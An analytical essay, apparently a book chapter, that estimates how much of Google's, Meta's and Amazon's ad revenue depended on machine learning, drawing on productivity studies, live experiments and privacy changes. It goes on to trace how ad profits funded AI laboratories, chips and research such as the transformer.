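If machine learning had been transforming the economy before 2022, output per hour should have grown faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues noted that American labor productivity grew by only 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2016, down from 2.8 percent from 1995 to 2004. Growth also slowed in 28 of the 29 other countries they looked at. Over the same years, image recognition and other AI systems improved very quickly.

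They considered four explanations:

- The hopes for AI might be false.
- The statistics might be missing its benefits.
- A few firms might be capturing the gains and wasting much of them in competition with one another.
- The benefits might take a long time to arrive, because firms first have to reorganize and invent new ways of working.

The third explanation is closest to the case against advertising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought it had some merit but preferred the fourth. They also found that productivity growth in one decade barely predicted growth in the next, so a slow decade doesn't rule out a fast one after it.

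Advertising was too small to have made much difference to these figures. The three firms' ad revenue in 2021 was less than 0.4 percent of world output. Even if all of it had been new output built up over 15 years, it would have added less than 0.03 percentage points a year to growth. Ad ranking could therefore have been valuable despite the slowdown, but the slowdown does show that whatever the advertising companies learned had not yet made the rest of the economy much more productive.

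Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, used millions of résumés to estimate how many workers with AI skills each listed American company employed, as a measure of its investment in AI. From 2010 to 2018, a company whose AI investment was one standard deviation higher had 19.5 percent more growth in sales and 18.1 percent more in employment. But sales per worker did not change, and neither did total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labor and capital used.

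That pattern would fit companies that used AI to take customers from competitors. But the companies that invested in AI also registered more trademarks and product patents, so they were apparently offering new things, and industries that invested more in AI grew as a whole. The industry finding covers only listed companies, though, and some of their growth may have been business taken from small unlisted ones. The gains were concentrated in companies that were already large, which is also what one would expect from Hanson's argument about pipes.

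Highfill and Samuels found a more positive result for a later period. After 2021, total factor productivity grew about 2 percentage points a year faster in industries that used AI heavily than in the rest, allowing for earlier differences. That result sorts industries by their AI use in 2022. When they sorted by use in 2018, which is a better guide to which industries had adopted machine learning before generative AI, the difference was no longer statistically significant. They had only two years of data after 2021 and called their results preliminary.

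### What the revenue leaves out

A gradualist can answer that revenue and GDP both miss most of the benefit of these systems. Part of that benefit goes to small sellers. Suppose a company makes climbing shoes for children, and one television viewer in a thousand might want a pair. If showing an ad to a thousand viewers costs $10, the company pays $10 for each potential customer it reaches. If a model can find an audience in which one person in fifty might want a pair, the company pays $0.50 for each potential customer at the same price per view.

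The company might not exist if reaching each customer cost $10, but it might do well if the cost were $0.50. Its sales could still displace other spending, but parents get shoes they could not have found before. The eBay results support this indirectly, since the ads worked on the people who knew least about eBay. By 2014 Facebook had over a million advertisers, far more than could have bought time on national television.

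A larger part of the benefit goes to users, who pay nothing for search engines and feeds. GDP counts most goods at their price, so a free search adds almost nothing to it directly. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers tried to measure the missing value in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being* (2019). They asked each person to choose between keeping a service and giving it up for a set period in return for money, and they varied the sum from person to person. The sum at which half would give up the service is its value to the median user.

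That sum was $17,530 for a year without any search engine, $8,414 for email and $322 for social media. Google's 2021 ad revenue would have been about $630 per American even if all of it had come from the United States. On these figures, consumer surplus from search is many times larger than the revenue.

The search figure is much less reliable than it looks because nobody actually had to go without search for a year. For Facebook, the researchers made some participants carry out their choice, and the median user wanted about $48 to give it up for a month.

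The surplus also comes from the whole service, not just from machine learning. Someone who gives up search engines loses access to the web's pages, the index of those pages and the ranking, and only the ranking depends much on machine learning. Suppose people would want $17,530 to give up search, but only $500 to switch to an engine with hand-written ranking rules. Machine learning would then account for $500 of the surplus, or about 3 percent. That would still be a lot of money across a whole country, but the $500 is hypothetical because nobody asked people to make that choice. Experiments that remove personalization and leave the rest of a service in place come closer to measuring the value of machine learning alone.

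Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson noted that GDP also missed benefits from earlier technologies, so the unmeasured value of free services can explain slow growth only if unmeasured value has grown faster than before. Several studies suggest that it accounts for little of the slowdown. Unmeasured value also would not count toward Christiano's prediction about takeoff, which concerns measured world output.

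For feeds, it is uncertain whether the surplus is even positive. Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid a random group of Facebook users to leave for four weeks, and those users reported being slightly happier. Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found that American students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while their fellow students stayed. But they would have paid an average of $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. Many of them used TikTok partly because others did, and a standard choice experiment would have counted their reluctance to leave while others stayed as a benefit.

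Those harms come from the whole service too, but there is some evidence about ranking itself. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose with the most recent posts from the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed more posts expressing hostility toward political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. A model can accurately predict what people will respond to, and earn its owner more money, without giving people more of what they want.

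## How much of the revenue depended on machine learning

Only part of whatever the economy gained from the $355 billion depended on learned models. No company reports what it would have earned without them, so any estimate has to come from experiments that changed one part of a system.

The share of sales that involved a model is a poor measure of how much revenue depended on it. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015), written by two Netflix employees, reported that recommendations influenced the choice of about 80 percent of the hours people streamed on Netflix. But *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimated that viewing would fall by only 16 percent if Netflix picked its recommendations at random, because most people would search for something or settle for a show that suited them less well. Similarly, models helped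 choose almost every ad that Google and Meta sold, but advertisers would have bought much of that ad space anyway.

The answer also depends on what replaces the model. Zielnicki and colleagues estimated the loss at 12 percent if Netflix showed everyone the same popular titles, and at 4 percent if it went back to matrix factorization, a leading method of about 2015 that learns embeddings from a table of who watched what. The 12 percent measures the value of personalization. Because matrix factorization is also machine learning, the 4 percent measures only the improvements of the last decade. For an advertising company, a fair replacement would be the best system its engineers could build without a trained model, perhaps one that multiplies each ad's bid by its average click rate so far and adds some hand-written rules about who sees what.

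### Gains from launching a new model

Cheng and colleagues tested "Wide & Deep" live in Google's app store, giving the full system to 1 percent of users and only its neural network to another 1 percent. The full system raised installs by 3.9 percent over the old model, and the network alone raised them by 2.9 percent. On past data, the network alone had ranked apps slightly worse than the old model, and mismatches like this are one reason companies rely on live tests.

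Most apps are free, so more installs do not necessarily mean more revenue. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, measured both clicks and revenue when it tested its Deep Interest Network, a model that gives more weight to the parts of a shopper's history that are relevant to the ad. A past search for swimsuits, for example, counts for more when the ad is for goggles. *Deep Interest Network for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2017) reports a test of almost a month on Alibaba's display ads, in which the model raised the click-through rate by up to 10 percent but revenue per thousand views by only 3.8 percent.

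A successor shows why the two can differ. In a test on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao in June and July 2018, described in *Deep Interest Evolution Network for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2018), CTR rose by 20.7 percent while the average price of a click fell by 3 percent. Revenue per view is the click rate times the price per click:

1.207 × 0.970 ≈ 1.171

Revenue per view therefore rose by 17.1 percent. That is a very large gain for one model, and later gains were much smaller. *Deep Context Interest Network for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2023) reports that its model earned 1.5 percent more revenue per thousand views than the 2017 model in a two-week test. In 2026 the trade site PPC Land reported that a new ranking model at Alibaba had raised the value of sales by 0.36 percent over 41 days.

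Adding up such gains over many years would give the wrong total for machine learning's contribution, for several reasons.

One problem with compounding the reported gains is that the comparisons overlap. Alibaba's tests in 2017 and 2018 both measured gains against what the engineers called a "base model". Compounding the gains of 3.8 and 17.1 percent gives 21.6 percent. But if the two base models were essentially the same, the 17.1 percent already includes most of the first model's gain, and the extra 4.5 points count that gain twice.

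A new model can also take activity from another part of the same service. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt reported that Netflix had many "local" successes, in which people watched more from the row of titles that engineers improved but no more in total. Fewer tests raised total viewing, and fewer still reduced cancellations.

Advertisers' fixed budgets can also make a test overstate how much revenue a new model adds. Suppose a shop will spend $100 a day, and its ads appear both to users with the new model and to an equal number with the old one. The new model finds clicks faster, so the shop spends $60 on the first group and has only $40 left for the second. The test shows a 50 percent gain in revenue. When the company gives everyone the new model, the shop still spends $100, and revenue does not rise unless the shop increases its budget because the ads work better.

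A Netflix test avoids some of these errors. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) studied 8,559,252 subscribers for 60 days from February to April 2025. Netflix froze the recommender for one group and gave the other every improvement it launched in that time. The test measures all the launches together, so it does not double-count gains that cancel out. The improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37 percent and the number of days on which people watched by 0.21 percent.

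Even these totals can't simply be added up over time. If Netflix had gained 0.21 percent every two months for ten years, the gains would compound to about 13 percent. But Zielnicki and colleagues estimated that going back ten years would lower essentially the same measure by only 4 percent. The two months with the 0.21 percent gain may have been unusually productive, and the 4 percent may be too low. But some improvements probably also lose their value as tastes and catalogs change, so engineers have to redo part of the work.

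Gomez-Uribe and Hunt instead estimated the value of the whole system. They believed that personalization and recommendations together saved Netflix more than $1 billion a year, about 15 percent of its 2015 revenue of $6.8 billion. They reasoned that better recommendations keep people from canceling. Netflix had over 65 million members, so each percentage-point drop in the monthly cancellation rate meant about 650,000 fewer members to replace every month. They said the rate had fallen by several points over the years Netflix was developing its recommender.

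But Netflix also added shows and improved its streaming in those years, and Gomez-Uribe and Hunt did not publish the calculation that separated these causes. The figure is a well-informed belief of people who had worked on the system. Still, it came out close to the later estimates of lost viewing, at 12 to 16 percent.

### Taking personalization away

An experiment that removes a working system can measure its whole effect at once, without adding up separate gains. The most drastic published example comes from Alibaba. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on 555,800 customers who visited the company's homepage. For a random group, the recommendation algorithm could not use any data about the customer, such as age or past purchases. It could still use data about products and sellers, so it mostly recommended popular products.

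According to CKGSB (2024), a Chinese business school where Sun now works, the number of different products recommended on the homepage fell from 4 million to about 280,000, and the top 1,000 filled 90 percent of the places. People clicked on a 75 percent smaller share of the products they saw. The value of sales from the homepage recommendations fell by 81 percent, and by even more for small and medium-sized sellers.

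USC Marshall (2023), an American business school, describes this in its account of the study as an 81 percent decline in purchases, but the figure does not cover everything people bought on Alibaba. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* that many of the same customers used the search bar instead. The table gives the average per customer, in the study's units.

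| | With personal data | Without | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales from homepage recommendations | 1.363 | 0.257 | −81% |
| Sales from search | 9.109 | 9.693 | +6% |
| Both together | 10.472 | 9.950 | −5% |

Search was so much bigger than the homepage that a 6 percent rise in search made up for more than half of the loss. The combined loss of 5 percent is uncertain, because a few large purchases can move the average a lot. If the errors in the two measurements are independent, the data are consistent with a range from an 11 percent loss to a 1 percent gain. The number of orders, a steadier measure, fell by about 9 percent by the same arithmetic, with a range of 7 to 11 percent.

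Yuan and colleagues also found that people compensated by using search. Without personal data, the homepage showed about 90 percent fewer clothes, and customers looked at 9 percent more clothes in search. Their queries became longer and more specific in the categories they usually cared about. People who knew what they wanted could search for it instead of relying on the recommender to predict it.

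This makes 5 to 9 percent a reasonable estimate of what homepage personalization added to sales, at least in the short run. It is too low for machine learning as a whole, because the search engine kept working normally and even the restricted homepage relied on product popularity learned from data. It also leaves out shoppers who might switch to another site after a year of bad recommendations. The effect on sales doesn't translate directly into advertising revenue, because this part of the homepage carried no sponsored products.

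Zielnicki and colleagues simulated worse Netflix recommendations rather than taking the recommender away from anyone. They built a statistical model of what about two million American subscribers chose to watch over 35 days, out of some 7,000 titles. To check the model, they ran an experiment in which Netflix showed some kinds of titles more often and others less, with about a million people in each of eight groups. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead had a correlation of 0.86 with what they watched.

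They also compared the chance that a person watches a title Netflix recommends to them with the chance that an average subscriber watches it without a recommendation. About 51 percent of the gap existed because the recommender picked people who were more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 42 percent came from picking people on whom a recommendation has an unusually strong effect, and only 7 percent from the effect a recommendation would have on anybody. Crediting the recommender with the whole gap would overstate its effect by a factor of two. eBay's advertisers made the same kind of mistake when they credited ads with sales to customers who would have come anyway.

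Zielnicki and colleagues point out that the simulated losses of 12 and 16 percent are probably too low, because their model assumes that people would trust bad recommendations as much as they trust the current ones.

Social media users cannot so easily search for what is missing from their feed. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the usual learned ranking on Facebook and Instagram with the newest posts first. More than 20,000 consenting users of each platform took part for three months around the 2020 American election. The volunteers were heavy users. On Facebook, those who kept the learned ranking spent 73 percent more time than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37 percent more. The chronological feed cut their time by about a fifth (1.37/1.73 ≈ 0.79). On Instagram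 the figures were 107 and 84 percent, a cut of about 11 percent.

If Facebook shows ads at a steady rate, people who spend a fifth less time there see roughly a fifth fewer ads. The loss could be larger or smaller, because the experiment changed the feed for a few people while everyone else kept the old one. Milli and colleagues noted that it could not capture how ranking affects what people post. They were concerned with political attitudes, but the same limitation applies to time spent. If everyone had a chronological feed, businesses and creators might post constantly to stay at the top, which would make the feed worse. The company could also respond with simple rules that the experiment didn't include, such as a limit on posts per account.

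Guess and colleagues changed the order of posts but did not replace the models that choose ads. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) came closer to doing so in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*. In their study, 1,810 American Facebook users installed a browser extension, which for some of them replaced each ad with one that Facebook had chosen for somebody else. Those users' ad clicks fell by a quarter of a standard deviation, and their time on Facebook fell by 13 percent over nineteen weeks.

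That last result is surprising, because another group had 82 percent of their ads hidden and spent only 6 percent more time on the site. People seem to mind irrelevant ads more than the small effect of hiding ads would suggest. But the sample was small, everyone in it used a desktop computer, and a broader index of their activity hardly changed. The experiment also cannot show what Facebook would have earned, since advertisers did not know about the swap and so could not adjust their bids.

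### Taking data away

Other studies examine what happens when an advertising system loses information about the user. *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du, 2020) compares prices on an ad exchange, where advertisers bid for each view. Ads shown to Americans who had used the industry's AdChoices program to opt out of ads based on their browsing earned 52 percent less than comparable ads shown to those who had not.

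People choose whether to opt out, so the two groups may differ in ways the comparison did not adjust for. Google avoided this problem in 2019 by randomly switching off third-party cookies, the small files that let advertisers recognize a person across sites, for some of the traffic to 500 large websites. The sites' average revenue from that traffic also fell by 52 percent. But Google had an interest in showing that cookies were valuable. A study in the same year by Veronica Marotta, Vibhanshu Abhishek and Alessandro Acquisti found that a cookie raised one large publisher's revenue by only about 4 percent.

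Even if 52 percent is correct, the industry would not necessarily lose half its revenue if everyone lost their cookies. Suppose a shoe company has $1,000 to spend and can recognize 90 percent of users. It will bid more for people it knows to be runners and less for strangers, so strangers look nearly worthless. If everyone becomes a stranger, the company still has $1,000 to spend on selling shoes. It may spend less because the ads work less well, but it can no longer move its money to users it recognizes.

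Evidence on how well the ads work is therefore more useful than a difference in price. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta* (2022), by Nils Wernerfelt, Anna Tuchman and colleagues, reports an experiment with more than 70,000 advertisers. Normally, Meta receives data from advertisers' websites on who bought something, and its models use that data to learn to show ads to people likely to buy. For a small share of users, the experiment instead optimized the models for clicks, which Meta can observe by itself. For the median advertiser, the cost of winning one additional customer rose 37 percent, from $43.88 to $60.19.

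At that price, each dollar would bring in 27 percent fewer customers. Meta's loss would depend on how advertisers responded. If they wanted the same number of customers, they would spend 37 percent more. If they kept their budgets fixed, Meta would lose no revenue. If they reduced spending in proportion to the customers each dollar brings in, Meta would lose 27 percent, and it could lose more if many of them were barely making a profit.

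A change Apple made in April 2021 gave a chance to see how much ad revenue depended on machine learning. Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and most people refused. In February 2022, Meta's chief financial officer, David Wehner, estimated that the change would cost the company about $10 billion that year, nearly 9 percent of its 2021 ad revenue. Meta's ad revenue fell slightly in 2022, to $113.6 billion, though a weaker economy and competition from TikTok also contributed. It rose to $131.9 billion in 2023, after Meta had put a lot of effort into models that could predict from less data.

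That recovery illustrates why losing data is different from losing machine learning. After Apple's change, Meta still had its models, which could use what people did inside Facebook and Instagram and infer some of the missing information. Hand-written rules would have made up for less of the lost data. In this respect, data-loss studies understate what machine learning contributes.

They overstate it in another way. An online shop can use tracking data without a model, with a simple rule such as "show these boots again to anyone who left them in the shopping cart". Advertisers also use the data to count their sales and decide whether to continue a campaign. When tracking stops, advertisers lose these uses as well as the better predictions. Some of the $10 billion therefore reflected the loss of data uses that needed no machine learning, and some of it probably went to Google and Amazon, whose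 search ads depended less on the tracking Apple restricted.

### Revenue that needed no learning

Some of the largest gains in the industry came from simple changes. Ron Kohavi, who ran Microsoft's experimentation team, and Stefan Thomke describe one in *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (2017). A Bing employee suggested lengthening the headlines of search ads by moving the first line of each ad's text into the headline. Managers gave the idea low priority, and more than six months passed before an engineer tried it in 2012. The change raised revenue by 12 percent, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, without hurting Bing's measures of user satisfaction.

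Few published model launches have matched that increase in revenue. Most ideas at Bing failed to improve anything, and Kohavi and Thomke present this one as the best revenue idea in Bing's history. But the change shows that a company can raise its revenue as much as a good new model would, without changing the model. The pricing changes that the court examined in the Google case are another example.

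Scale probably mattered more than either. Bing had a learned click model by 2009 and employed very good engineers. In its fiscal year 2021, Microsoft earned about $9 billion from search and news advertising, while Google earned $149 billion from search. A better click model cannot explain a sixteenfold difference. Google had far more searches to sell ads on and more advertisers competing for each one. It also had more clicks to train its models on, so part of the benefit of scale came through machine learning.

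Default placement brought in many of those searches. Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default on other companies' phones and browsers, according to the 2024 ruling in the antitrust case. The ruling also cited an internal projection that, without the default on Apple's devices, Google would lose 60 to 80 percent of its searches on iPhones and iPads and $28 to $33 billion in net revenue. The Apple contract alone was therefore worth as much as a very successful decade of improvements to a model.

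Subtracting the shares of everything else from total revenue does not give machine learning's share, because the factors multiply. Suppose a search engine earns $100, and would lose 30 percent of its visits without its default contracts and 40 percent of its revenue per visit without machine learning. Losing the contracts alone would cost $30, and losing the models alone would cost $40. Losing both would leave 0.7 × 0.6 × $100 = $42, a loss of $58 rather than $70. Each is worth more to a company that also has the other, so the separate shares of all the things a company needs can easily add up to more than 100 percent.

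### Between 5 and 50 percent

About $180 billion of the $355 billion came from search advertising: $149 billion at Google and $31 billion from product searches at Amazon. The other $175 billion came from ads in places where people had not asked for anything in particular. Meta earned $115 billion of that, YouTube $29 billion, and the ads that Google places on other companies' sites and apps $32 billion. The table shows three possible shares of revenue that depended on machine learning, each with one combination of losses that would produce it.

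| Share due to learning | Amount | Loss in search without learning | Loss elsewhere without learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $18 billion | 2% | 8% |
| 20% | $71 billion | 10% | 30% |
| 50% | $178 billion | 35% | 65% |

Five percent looks too low for the share of revenue that depended on machine learning. It would mean that Meta, YouTube and Google's display ads would have lost only about 8 percent of their revenue without any learned models. Yet Meta expected to lose nearly 9 percent from Apple's change alone, which left its models running and affected only some of their data. In a separate experiment, a chronological feed reduced time on Facebook by about a fifth without changing how ads were chosen.

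For feeds and display ads, plausible assumptions give a revenue loss of 30 percent or more. Suppose a feed with simple rules kept 85 percent of the time people spent on it, which lies between the results for Facebook and Instagram. Suppose also that ads chosen by simple rules were worth 75 percent as much per view, close to what the Meta experiment implies if advertisers cut spending in proportion to results. Revenue would then be 0.85 × 0.75, or 64 percent of its former level. If the ads were instead worth half as much as before, as the studies of opt-outs and cookies suggest, revenue would be about 43 percent.

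The loss is harder to estimate for search, because no company has published a test that removes machine learning from search ads. It would probably be smaller, because the query already shows what the person wants, and simply counting each ad's past clicks would show that ad B from the earlier auction gets five times as many clicks as ad A. Yahoo ranked its search ads by bid alone until early 2007 and still earned billions of dollars a year, although it was losing ground to Google, which had taken click rates into account since 2002. A loss of 5 to 20 percent seems plausible, but this range is a judgment.

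If the loss was 5 to 20 percent in search and 30 to 55 percent elsewhere, machine learning accounted for about 17 to 37 percent of the total, or roughly $60 to $130 billion. The lower part of that range is more likely if all three companies lost their models at once, since advertisers would have had fewer good places to move their money. The 20 percent value fits the experiments best of the three in the table.

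Machine learning could account for 50 percent of the revenue if the term includes counting past clicks. Without it, Google would then have lost Navboost too, and could not have known which ads people ignored. Many users would probably have left over the years, but no experiment has tested so drastic a change. The case for 50 percent rests mostly on the argument that a small loss of quality compounds as users leave, data shrinks and advertisers leave too. That may well be true over a decade, but none of the experiments lasted a year.

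A better experiment would replace the learned feed ranking and ad selection, separately and together, with the best simple rules that a good team could write in a few months. It would randomly assign whole regions instead of individual users, as eBay did when it turned off its search ads. Most of a person's friends, and many of the local businesses that advertise to them, would then be in the same group as that person. Advertisers would set a separate budget for each region so that money could not move between the groups. The test would have to last at least a year to show whether users and advertisers gradually leave.

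Facebook has run a test for much longer than that, a nine-year experiment, cited by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, on how the number of ads affects the time people spend there. The cost would not be prohibitive either. If regions that accounted for 1 percent of Meta's 2021 ad revenue lost 30 percent of that revenue for a year, Meta would give up about $345 million. But it would mainly learn the value of something it doesn't intend to remove, and it would have little reason to publish the result.

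## Whether advertising and recommendation paid for and produced general AI

Google and Facebook spent some of their revenue, however much of it depended on learned models, on laboratories that were trying to build much more capable ones. An industry can help a later technology by funding it, building its machines, training its people or discovering its methods. The advertising business supplied a lot of the money but very few of the methods, so one could see it either as a stage in the development of general AI or as a funder of other people's work.

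### Laboratories that lived on ad profits

DeepMind's founders started the company in London in 2010 to build general AI. It had almost nothing to sell when Google bought it in 2014 for £400 million, the price given in BusinessLIVE's *Google’s DeepMind swallows £1.1bn in funding as losses mount* (2020). By 2018 its staff costs had nearly doubled to £400 million a year, and it owed Google's parent company, Alphabet, £883 million, according to City AM's *Google-owned AI firm Deepmind suffers ballooning losses as debt mounts*. In 2019 Google waived a debt of £1.1 billion.

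| Year | DeepMind's revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £54 million | −£302 million |
| 2018 | £103 million | −£470 million |
| 2019 | £266 million | −£477 million |
| 2020 | £826 million | +£44 million |
| 2023 | £1,527 million | +£113 million |
| 2024 | £1,325 million | +£174 million |

DeepMind seems to have become profitable in 2020, but its customers were mainly other Alphabet companies. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* mentioned a suspicion of "creative accounting". DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 describes all of that year's revenue as payment from companies in the same group for research and development. Alphabet paid for DeepMind throughout, first by covering its losses and later by buying its research, so revenue plus loss is a better guide to what the laboratory cost. For 2019 that sum was about £742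 million ($950 million), or 0.7 percent of Google's ad revenue of about $135 billion.

Google started Google Brain in 2011 and merged it with DeepMind in 2023. Facebook started Facebook AI Research (FAIR) in 2013. Neither department filed its own accounts. Their costs are included in research and development budgets that also covered phones, maps and headsets, and that reached $31.6 billion at Alphabet and $24.7 billion at Meta in 2021. In Patel's *Mark Zuckerberg*, a podcast interview from April 2024, Zuckerberg said the company had seen FAIR as a research group, not a product, and had expected discoveries on the way to general intelligence to improve everything Facebook did.

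Ad profits let managers spend freely, and AI was only one of the things they spent on. Meta's virtual reality division lost about $10 billion in 2021, more than ten times what DeepMind had cost in 2019.

OpenAI does not fit this pattern well. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose donors pledged $1 billion but gave a little over $130 million. In 2019 it set up a company that could accept investment. Microsoft invested $1 billion in it that year and a reported $10 billion in 2023. Microsoft made most of its money from software and cloud computing, and only about 5 percent from advertising.

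Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led its first funding round, and Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, led the next. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used machine learning to trade. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson had listed automated trading and ad targeting among the most profitable uses of AI, so in DeepSeek's case narrow prediction paid for a general model, though through trading rather than advertising.

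Some ad money reached these laboratories too. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Google became a large investor in Anthropic in 2023.

Meta now puts ad revenue into general AI on a far larger scale. Meta (2026) reported that its third-quarter revenue rose by $13.4 billion from a year earlier, to $64.6 billion, and its costs by $20.9 billion. Its operating margin fell from 40 to 20 percent. Not all of that spending was on AI, but the same announcement introduced what Zuckerberg called "our first frontier model". By then Meta had run an enormous ad business and a respected AI laboratory for more than a decade, and companies with no ad business of their own had reached the frontier years earlier.

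### Chips for voice search and short videos

Google's engineers discussed specialized chips as early as 2006 and decided against them, because the few programs that would benefit could run almost for free on spare capacity. According to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), they changed their minds after a 2013 projection showed that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the neural networks that recognized their speech would force Google to double its data centers. Google then designed, built and installed the first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) in 15 months, aiming for ten times the performance per dollar of a graphics processor (GPU).

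The first TPU could only run models that were already trained. For training, Google bought ordinary GPUs, chips that Nvidia and others had developed to draw images in video games.

Jouppi and colleagues also break down the chips' workload in July 2016. The simplest kind of neural network accounted for 61 percent, and one of its two main examples was RankBrain, part of Google's search ranking. Networks for sequences such as text or speech accounted for 29 percent, including part of Google Translate. Networks for images and similar data accounted for 5 percent, including the one in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Search was therefore an early user of the TPU, and search ads paid for it, but Google built it because of speech recognition. Later versions could also train models, and Google used them for its Gemini language models. The TPU is probably the clearest case of hardware that was first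 used in an ad-funded service and later used for general AI.

Facebook's best-known GPU purchase had more to do with recommendation, and with luck. Patel asked Zuckerberg how he had known to buy Nvidia's H100 GPUs in 2022, before ChatGPT. Zuckerberg said he bought them for Reels, the company's short videos. Facebook and Instagram had mostly ranked posts from accounts a person followed, which gave them thousands of candidates. Recommending videos from strangers raised that to hundreds of millions. The company didn't have enough GPUs to train the models it needed, and it was falling behind TikTok. To avoid another shortage, Zuckerberg ordered twice as many GPUs as Reels and the feed needed.

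He told Patel that he had expected the extra processors to be useful for training some kind of large model, probably one related to content. He said the purchase "came from being behind" and only looked clever afterward. Meta later trained its Llama 3 language models on two clusters of 22,000 to 24,000 GPUs each, together about 13 percent of the 350,000 it planned to have by the end of 2024. Meta used much of the rest to train and run recommenders.

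Reels gave Meta a head start of perhaps a year in getting scarce processors, but the processors would have existed without Reels, since Nvidia was already selling them to everyone who could pay.

### People who crossed over

A few people moved from ad models to general AI. Thore Graepel, the first author of the paper on Bing's click model, later joined DeepMind and worked on AlphaGo. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, had helped write a program that identified what a text was about in Google's early years. Google used the program to match ads to web pages, according to Steven Levy's history of the company, *In the Plex* (2011).

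More often, the ad companies hired university-trained researchers and paid them to continue their research. Facebook recruited Yann LeCun from New York University to run FAIR. In 2013, Google hired Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and two of his students. One of the students, Ilya Sutskever, left to help found OpenAI. Dario Amodei worked at Baidu, a Chinese search company also funded by ads, and at Google Brain before joining OpenAI and later co-founding Anthropic. So even the laboratories that did not depend on ad money employed people whom ad companies had paid for years.

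### Where embeddings and transformers came from

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google published word2vec, a fast way to learn an embedding for every word in a language. It trains a small network on billions of words of text to predict a word from its neighbors, or the neighbors from the word. "Coffee" and "tea" appear beside many of the same words, so they have similar embeddings. Differences between embeddings also carry meaning. If you subtract the embedding for "man" from the one for "king" and add the one for "woman", the nearest word to the result is usually "queen".

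Mikolov had studied language models as a doctoral student, and the idea of learning word embeddings with a neural network goes back at least to work at the University of Montreal around 2000. None of this work came from predicting clicks. In 2016, the engineers who designed YouTube's recommender wrote that a language model of this kind had inspired their video embeddings.

Recommendation researchers also have some claim to the idea of embeddings. Matrix factorization, which became popular through Netflix's public recommendation contest of 2006 to 2009, learns embeddings for users and films from people's ratings. Recommendation and language researchers had found similar tools for similar problems, but the language researchers' version led to today's general models.

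The transformer came from machine translation. To translate "The dog crossed the road because it was hungry" into French, a program has to work out what "it" refers to. A transformer does this with attention. For each word it computes a query q, a list of numbers that represents what the word is looking for, and for every word in the sentence a key k, which represents what that word offers. It multiplies the query by each key, entry by entry, adds up the products, and turns the totals into weights:

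weight of word i = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

d is the length of the lists, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the words, so the weights add up to 1. If only "dog" and "road" matter, and the scaled totals for "it" are 2 for "dog" and 0 for "road", the weights are e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88 for "dog" and 0.12 for "road". The network updates its representation of "it" with a mixture that is mostly "dog", and repeats the process over many layers.

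Researchers in Montreal and Bremen added attention to an older kind of translation network in 2014. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), eight researchers, nearly all of them at Google, showed that a network could rely on attention alone. Because this network could process all the words of a sentence at once, it was much faster to train on modern chips. OpenAI used the design for its first GPT model a year later.

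Google's translation service was free, so ads paid for this research. The cost was small, though, because the largest model in the paper took three and a half days to train on eight GPUs.

Ad ranking gave engineers less reason to invent such a thing, because a click model only has to produce one number in a few milliseconds, while a translation system has to produce a whole sentence in which every word depends on the others. Alibaba's Deep Interest Network, which came out the same year, used a simpler form of attention to pick out the parts of a shopper's history relevant to an ad. This worked well enough for ranking ads, and nobody turned it into a general model.

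### What each kind of model gains from scale

Developers of general models rely on a regularity called a scaling law. As they increase a model's size, its training data and its computation, its prediction error falls along a smooth curve. In 2022 a team at Meta looked for the same regularity in click prediction. Ardalani, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Scaling Laws for Recommendation Models*, found that error followed a power law plus a constant:

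error = αx^(−β) + γ

Here x is the amount of data, parameters or computation, β sets how fast the error falls as x grows, and γ is a floor that the error can't go below, however large x is. For data, β was about 0.1, so ten times as much data reduced the error above the floor by about a fifth (10^−0.1 ≈ 0.79). The floor was 0.98 in the units used. If a model's error was 1.00, ten times as much data would reduce it only to about 0.996.

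Adding parameters hardly helped. The number of parameters in Facebook's recommendation models grew 20-fold between 2019 and 2021, while the training data grew only 2.4-fold. Ardalani and colleagues concluded that parameter scaling was "out of steam" for this design, and pointed out that language models were still gaining a lot from size.

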